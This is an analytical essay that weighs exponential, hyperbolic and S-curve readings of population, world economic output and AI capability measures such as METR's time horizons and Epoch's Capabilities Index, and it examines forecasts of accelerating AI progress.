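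His list has three milestones for the twentieth century: one around modern physics, radio, cars and aeroplanes; one around DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy; and one for the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. To beat that, 2025 would have needed at least four developments of the same importance, and it did not have them, even on a generous count of advances in AI.

The fitted curve ends before 2025. It puts the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one arriving every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The pattern is exponential only when plotted against the milestone's number on the list. Each gap is a little under half the one before, so the curve is hyperbolic in calendar time.

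Modis preferred a bell-shaped curve, which plots the growth rate of an S-curve. It put the peak of change in the mid-1990s and the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. He argued that the exponential had already failed because no candidate for a new milestone was in sight in 2012. That autumn a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. If historians date an AI milestone to the early 2020s, both curves will have been wrong, since the gap after the internet will have been some 27 years, compared with 14 in the exponential fit and 38 in the bell curve.

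### The population that was due to become infinite

Counting people is more reliable than counting turning points, at least for recent centuries. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a formula to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

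*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. When no years remain, the formula gives infinity. The formula was based on the idea that people who can communicate join forces against nature, so a larger population is better at keeping itself alive and grows faster.

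The date is now a few weeks away. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The real population stayed ahead of the doomsday formula for more than thirty years after the paper came out, even though the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year, and then began to fall. Someone checking the formula in 1980 could have concluded that it was too cautious. The growth rate is now below 0.9 percent, and the United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion. A curve can thus stay close to its forecast for decades after the mechanism behind it has failed, and a falling growth rate shows the failure earlier.

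The formula described a real process until families began having fewer children as they grew richer, and better technology stopped leading to more people. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models that process. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. In a poor farming society, better technology lets the population grow until incomes fall back to subsistence. Together, these two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, so population follows a hyperbola.

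Kremer found that relation in estimates going back to one million BC, and it held until birth rates fell in the twentieth century, which his model allowed for. He then looked for a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the rest of humanity. If more people mean faster progress, the largest region should have been the most advanced when ships reconnected them. By his figures, around 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa held about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the prediction, but with five cases, differences in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate might explain it equally well.

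The figures in his long series for dates before modern censuses are largely educated guesses, a weakness that later work on economic growth inherited. Timothy Guinnane (2023), an economic historian, made this objection in a paper titled *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*. If the people who made the estimates assumed smooth growth between a few anchor dates, a smooth curve will fit the estimates very well.

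### Output: one hyperbola or several steps

Once birth rates fall, economic output is a better measure of what people can do than population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a hyperbolic model to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of futures instead of a single path. In the best fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half (an exponent of about 0.55). The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

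With an exponent of 0.55, a hyperbola without shocks reaches infinity in 28 years only if growth starts at about 6.5 percent a year. The world economy was growing at about 3 percent in 2019, and at that starting rate the same equation takes about sixty years. The equation also requires growth to speed up from now on, whereas World Bank figures show world growth slowing from an average above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that steady growth is not the natural state of an economy over very long periods, and that explosion and collapse both deserve some thought.

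In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, interpreted the same kind of data as showing that the economy grows exponentially at one steady rate for a very long time, then changes to a much faster steady rate. He used 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The economic historian Brad De Long had derived most of them from population by assuming that income per person stayed near subsistence. A hyperbola fitted to the data had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. A sum of four exponential curves had an error of 1.8 percent.

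Part of that advantage comes from flexibility, because Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. One of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, also had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only to smooth the Industrial Revolution. So he tried a second model with three curves and an adjustable transition. Two curves *x* and *y* combine as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If *a* is large, the total switches abruptly to the higher curve, and if *a* is near zero, the change is very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.09 for the change from farming to industry.

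| | Sum of four exponentials | Three exponentials, adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of a next mode, if it resembles past ones | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |
| Possible dates for the next change | 1963 to 2162 | 1976 to 2120 |

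The last two rows come from assuming that the next jump will be about as large as earlier ones and come after a similar amount of growth. Hanson preferred the second model and concluded that within a century the economy might be doubling every two weeks or so. In his illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

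He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual rise was 37-fold. Since he wrote, growth has instead been slower than the preferred model predicts. In that model, the industrial curve catches up with the older ones in 2020, when output should be growing by about 5.7 percent a year and accelerating toward 11.6 percent. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3 to 3.5 percent, depending on how one weights rich and poor countries. If industry's true doubling time is nearer 20 years than 6, the estimated doubling time of the next mode also lengthens, from two weeks to a month and a half, even before allowing for uncertainty in the size of the jump.

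In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel of Oxford found weak evidence that economic growth has followed one long hyperbola. The early data are too poor to show a smooth rise in growth rates, and the better data since about 1500 are compatible with a single increase in growth rates around the Industrial Revolution.

### Computing in the economy

Computing is the obvious place to look for signs of a jump in growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), William Nordhaus worked out what an economy on its way to a singularity should look like. Rapid progress in one sector speeds up the whole economy only if that sector's share grows. This can happen through demand, if people spend more of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, or through supply, if computers and other information capital replace workers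 so easily that an ever larger share of income goes to capital.

Each route would show up in economic statistics, and Nordhaus looked for the signs in US data. Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not speeding up, and neither was the growth of capital relative to output. Cheaper information goods did not come to dominate people's spending, since buyers tend to spend the money they save on things that have not become cheaper, such as health care and housing. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that it would take about a century to reach the threshold.

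Productivity growth since 2000 supports his view so far. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by about 2.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2007 and by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil now gives, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about 500-fold from 2007 to 2019, while output per hour rose by only about 20 percent. Productivity growth has picked up since 2019 to roughly 2 percent a year, still below the rate of the early 2000s.

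Slower growth doesn't prove that a ceiling is near. Modis fitted an S-curve to US output and expected growth to fall progressively from 2013. Growth has averaged about 2.5 percent a year since then, a little more than in the thirteen years before.

### Growth rates that jumped

The best-supported finding in this work is that the growth rate of the world economy has risen enormously at least once and probably twice. The rise that came with industry is beyond dispute. Output per person barely changed for thousands of years before about 1800, and has since grown by 1 to 2 percent a year in the countries that industrialised. The earlier rise, which came with farming, is inferred from rough population estimates, but no plausible correction to them would remove it.

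A forecaster therefore can't dismiss much faster growth just because it has never happened. An economist in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous thousand years would have missed the Industrial Revolution. But no one could have predicted it from that trend, and no one can work out the date or size of another jump from the trend now. Hanson's candidate dates span two centuries, and some had already passed when he wrote.

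The two jumps in Hanson's history also differ in shape from the popular drawing. On a logarithmic axis, the drawing's curve would keep getting steeper, while Hanson's history shows straight stretches joined by bends. Growth after each bend is exponential again, at a faster rate. The industrial bend took well over a century, and the world's growth rate stopped rising about fifty years ago.

If there is another growth mode, Hanson's model suggests it would first appear as a small sector that already grows at the new rate while the rest of the economy does not. The number of scientific journals grew this way after 1750, doubling about every 15 years while world output took around a century. Hanson adds that nearly all fast-growing sectors slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. The AI industry, with investment growing by more than 70 percent a year, looks like such a sector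 today. Whether it slows like the rest depends on whether AI can do enough of the economy's work, including research, to make everything else grow faster too.

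## Do measurements of AI ability bend upward?

Urban and Howard put no numbers on their axes for intelligence and performance, but two research groups have since built numerical scales. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that an AI model can do. Epoch AI publishes the Capabilities Index, the graph that gave Clark vertigo. On both scales, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. Plotted on a linear axis, METR's numbers curve sharply upward like Urban's graph, while Epoch's rise more gradually, although the two scales cover many of the same models.

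### How METR gets a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures AI ability in terms of human working time. Researchers collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They hire professionals with about five years' experience on average, ask them to finish each task as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI model with tools for running code then attempts every task six times.

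The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. METR summarizes the decline with a logistic curve, which can be written as

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *P* is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes people time *t*, and β sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of under four minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, criticizes the graph for this reason, arguing that unreliability is the main fault of current AI and that a chart requiring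 only 50% success does not address it. METR replies that measuring 99% horizons would require many more very short tasks, and that it expects those horizons to follow a similar trend, as the 80% horizons do.

People often misread the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually works several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares the AI with a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code would need less time, so an eight-hour horizon falls well short of a day of an experienced employee's work.

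### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The horizons in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last two columns show how high each model would be on two charts, both 10 centimetres tall.

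| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Ordinary axis, 0 to 12 hours | Logarithmic axis, 1 to 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.6 mm | 2.0 cm |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 0.6 cm | 5.3 cm |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 10 cm | 9.5 cm |

On the ordinary axis, three quarters of the climb happens in the last six months. The line on the logarithmic axis also bends upward, but much less. A doubling took more than six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

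On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its plot, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it published three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which it considered robust. METR then rebuilt the test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are more open-ended and far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

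### Which doubling time?

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks, up from 170, and reported a doubling time for each of three periods. The table also shows what the horizon would be after two years of growth at each rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

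| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours, under two working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 255 hours, about six weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours, about 40 weeks |

Later estimates fall between the last two rows. In May and June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

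The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite, the estimate for the GPT-4 version of November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the one for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 34-fold to 89-fold. Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better but concedes that its slightly different mix of difficulty leads to a slightly different trend.

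A correction in March 2026 reduced the measured growth. METR had made a mistake in regularization, a statistical step that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Fixing it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and barely changed those of older models (METR 2026). The best models now fail so few tasks that small decisions in the analysis change the results.

### How far to trust the numbers

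Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

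Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line moves up without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had put stronger testers on the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

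Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a more basic criticism. METR's tasks involve no other people, rarely punish mistakes and seldom limit resources, and Witkin also thinks the human sample is small and biased. METR itself had already listed most of the differences from real work, and found that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph goes too far. The tasks have the same faults for every model, so they can still show that newer models do better on this kind of work, though not how much of an engineer's job a model could do.

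Measurements of AI ability on one kind of work don't show much about other kinds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with rougher data. It reports similar exponential trends that start from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a single line for "AI" averages over those differences.

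### The same models on another scale

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and the difference between them predicts the model's result. Only differences matter, so Epoch can choose the zero and the size of a point. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since, with a fairly straight line on each side of that single bend.

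Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, a five-point gain on Epoch's index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months, which is the rate METR's followers see on the horizon chart. Under this rule, the horizon is a constant times 2^(index/5), so a steady climb on the index and a steep upward curve on the horizon chart describe the same test results.

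Changing the scale can turn any rising curve into any other. Suppose the best model scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five successive years, a straight line. Reporting 2^score instead gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an exponential. Reporting 1/(6 − score) gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, and then infinity in the sixth year if the straight line continues. Reporting 1 − 2^(−score) gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, which levels off below 1. The four curves have different shapes, but they all rank the models in the same order and show AI passing each level in the same year, because changing the labels on the vertical axis can't move a point sideways.

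In chess, a 400-point rating lead makes the stronger player's expected score about ten times the weaker player's, and an 800-point lead makes it about a hundred times. A player whose rating climbs steadily therefore has odds against a fixed opponent that climb exponentially. Few people would say that the player's skill is exploding, though the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

The shape of a curve is therefore meaningful only if equal steps on its scale match equal steps in something outside it. METR's scale fits this condition better, since an employer who buys 12 hours of programming pays three times as much as one who buys four. But tasks that take people longer are not necessarily harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty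 hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose roughly linearly with the logarithm. A model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has thus improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both moves are tenfold. METR's time horizons for the best models rose from a few minutes to an hour between early 2024 and early 2025, so the period that gives an 89-day doubling time starts in the range where difficulty hardly rises, which may explain some of its faster growth.

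In a May 2026 lecture that used Epoch's index, Clark compared the achievements of AI systems to trees in a forest and said that "the growth rate of the whole forest is increasing over time". Whether that is true depends on the scale. On METR's linear axis it is true, as it is for any exponential. On the index Clark showed, the rate had increased once, about two years before he spoke, and then held steady.

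Neither scale measures the intelligence plotted on the popular curves. Both depend mostly on questions whose answers a program can check, which are also the ones companies can most easily train on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and its developers reward the attempts that succeed, so the method works best where success is easy to verify. In its November update, METR tested work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve for this kind of judgement would start lower than the published ones, and nobody has enough measurements yet to know its shape.

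### A bend in Anthropic's scores

The best evidence of a recent upward bend comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, from August to October 2026, and published their report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the gain to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

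The finding spread quickly. Rodriguez writes in a podcast script, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), that the line "suddenly gets about twice as steep" around October 2025. But a line that becomes twice as steep on an index like Epoch's has changed from one straight slope to another, as it did in 2024. To match the curve in popular drawings, it would have to keep getting steeper.

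Even the single bend depends on which models one plots. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone also fit one big jump at Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. The bend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the points several ways and found that they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

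"Two years of progress in one" assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down, and relabelling the axis could shrink the bend or remove it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to the normal pace look like a surge. METR also says the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

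Other companies' numbers give weaker support. Naam points out that Anthropic's rise was partly catching up with the leaders. OpenAI tracks the frontier with an internal version of the same index, which has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. If every five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, OpenAI's figure would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.7. The trend line through Anthropic's newest models climbs 29 points a year, which by the same rule would mean a doubling every two months.

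### The superexponential forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the bend central to its forecast. In its superexponential version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the doubling that starts in April 2026 takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite 40 months after that date, in August 2029.

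In a long critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal found little support in METR's data for the shape of the curve. The model was also oddly insensitive to its starting point. The total time depends only on the length of the first doubling, so an AI with a horizon of one second would reach an infinite horizon after the same 40 months as one with a horizon of 16 hours. The forecast therefore depends little on how capable AI is today and mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

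Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but defended the shape of its curve. He argued that people can carry out projects of any length, so an AI that could do everything a person can would have an infinite time horizon. Anyone who expects such an AI by some date must therefore expect the curve to go vertical by then. He also thought the skills needed for one-year and two-year projects differ less than those needed for one-hour and two-hour tasks.

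This is a good argument about METR's scale, so it provides little evidence about an explosion in ability. An AI that succeeds at 60 percent of tasks whatever their length has an infinite 50% horizon, because its chance of success never falls to one half, and it has no 80% horizon at all. Such an AI might be no better than a competent but careless employee. In METR's formula, the horizon can grow to infinity simply because the slope β shrinks towards zero and the success curve flattens.

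Some of that flattening may already be happening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula, fitted to each month's two rates, gives a β of about 1 in March and 0.66 in October. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A fit to two points is crude, and staff may have changed what they asked of the agents. But Naam also gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's fuller data, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that the horizons people infer from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer than these.

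If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, exponential growth would make it a lag of only five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because at 80% success OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark one. If so, the benchmark curve is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at useful work, even if it fits the benchmark results well.

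Models have improved faster on the benchmark than the forecast's early critics expected, but more slowly than it predicted. After GPT-5 came out, another commenter in tdo's thread called its 25-minute horizon at 80% success strong evidence against the superexponential line, which predicted 4 hours by the end of 2025. The commenter thought no model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure that year. Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, a few months behind the line. But according to Naam, the original chart showed that by November 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. By converting scores on Anthropic's index into task lengths, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models were at 30 to 40 hours.

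The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its April 2026 update estimated the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. After METR's Anthropic report, Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". He changed his mind more because of evidence that AI is speeding up research than because of any new fit to the horizon curve.

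### Four curves through one point

METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential clearly fit best. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown in the data, small changes would produce very different ceilings. Both decisions are reasonable, but they leave open which curve progress will follow over the next few years.

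All four curves in the table start at a horizon of 16 hours, with a current doubling time of four months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,600 hours, a hundred times the starting value. The double exponential and the hyperbola are the two sequences compared earlier, and their doubling times both shrink by about 10 percent at first. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Months later | S-curve | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
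|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 hours | 128 hours | 166 hours | 167 hours |
| 24 | 630 hours | 1,020 hours | 2 years | 3 years |
| 36 | 1,340 hours | 4 years | 200 years | 30,000 years |
| 40 | 1,460 hours | 8 years | Over 1,000 years | Infinite |

After a year, the highest forecast is 1.4 times the lowest, while the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 13 times the lower end. One more year of readings that noisy would not be enough to distinguish a ceiling from explosive growth. The double exponential and the hyperbola are nearly identical for the first 12 months and stay close for another year. Zvi makes the same point in *Quickly, There's No Time* about forecasts for 2027, where "small changes in how fast things accelerate can become dramatic differences".

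After two years the shapes do separate, provided the horizon can still be measured. Measuring a horizon of 1,000 hours requires tasks longer than that, and METR's method requires skilled people to complete them. One attempt at one task would occupy a professional for more than six months, and METR averages the times of several people who succeed. METR could use expert estimates instead, as it did for 26 of its 31 longest tasks in January, but then the length of the tasks, and so the shape of the curve, would depend mainly on guesses about how long people would have taken.

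## How long does AI take to pass through the human range?

Urban's last drawing shows human intelligence as a single thin line, which the curve for machines crosses at one point. But people's abilities differ widely in almost everything they do, so a machine can beat a beginner and still lose to a champion. The human range is the span between a weak human performer and the best one. The drawing is right only if that range is so narrow that AI crosses it almost at once.

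### The case for a thin line

In his second post on Wait But Why, Urban draws intelligence as a staircase, with animals on the lower steps, all of humanity on one step, and many more steps above. He guesses that a self-improving machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one. Once it is two steps above people, each step might take hours, and at ten steps above, it might climb four steps every second. He offers no data for these times. Because he puts everybody on the same step, the staircase cannot show a machine that is smarter than some people but not others.

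In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be dangerous, draws intelligence as a very long line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end and the two people almost touching. In everyday life, he writes, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that the two people's brains have the same parts and differ only by "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both far more. Nick Bostrom made the same comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

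If an average person and Einstein are close in intelligence, AI should pass from one to the other very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with invented dates. A program that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

When Yudkowsky showed his scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to the science fiction that had introduced him to planet-sized minds when he was twelve, though he admits that fiction is not evidence. His scale combines the claim that minds far beyond Einstein's are possible with the claim that little separates Einstein from a dull person. Even if the first claim is true, AI could take decades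 to get from a dull person's level to Einstein's.

### Similar brains, unequal people

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, rejects the argument that AI will cross the human range "in a blink" because human brains are so similar. A car with a cut fuel line has almost the same design as one that runs, but nobody would conclude that building a working car is easy once you have a broken one.

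Brains may also differ in how damaged they are, because every generation inherits new harmful mutations and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain has nearly the same structure as anyone else's. An AI at that person's level would still be far below a living person's level.

The same page gives evidence that people's performance differs by large multiples. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Training and motivation explain some of these gaps, so the gaps do not measure raw intelligence.

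The distance between people and animals also depends on the scale. Slate Star Codex tries the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, and gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. By subtraction, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is more than twice the gap between mice and chimpanzees. By ratio it is smaller, since humans score three times as high as chimpanzees and chimpanzees score five times as high as mice. Brain size is a crude stand-in for intelligence, but a better measure would still leave the choice between subtraction and ratio.

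AI Impacts concludes that human variation alone provides very little evidence about the pace of AI. The remaining evidence is the record of what machines have done.

### Preschooler to researcher in eight years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a chart in which AI takes years to pass through the human range. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he compares GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. The chart plots "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms, on a logarithmic axis against the years, with the human stages marked up the side.

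According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's abstract of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add another half. Together they increase effective compute about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner expected a second jump of that size to bring general AI by 2027, meaning a system that can do an AI researcher's job. AI would then have gone from preschooler to researcher in eight years, along a straight line on a logarithmic graph. He expects explosive growth only after that, when AI does AI research.

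Only the years and the compute on Aschenbrenner's chart are measurements, and he chose the human labels himself. A critique on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, called the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high-school student a "leap of faith" on which the rest of the forecast depends. GPT-4 knew more law and medicine than any student, but its time horizon on METR's software tasks was only four minutes. Someone who judged it by the length of project it could finish would put it much lower on the chart, and the next level up would be something less than a researcher.

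### From beginner to champion

Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked at tasks that machines have already mastered and counted the years the machines took to go from matching beginners to matching the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts (checkers) | Between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
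| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts (2020) also found that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

Choosing the start and end of each period involves some judgement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the end at 1994, when the program Chinook took the world title. Chinook won the title because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six draws, and it never won a match against him. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but they played only three games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore also relies on a version from October 2017, which won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke.

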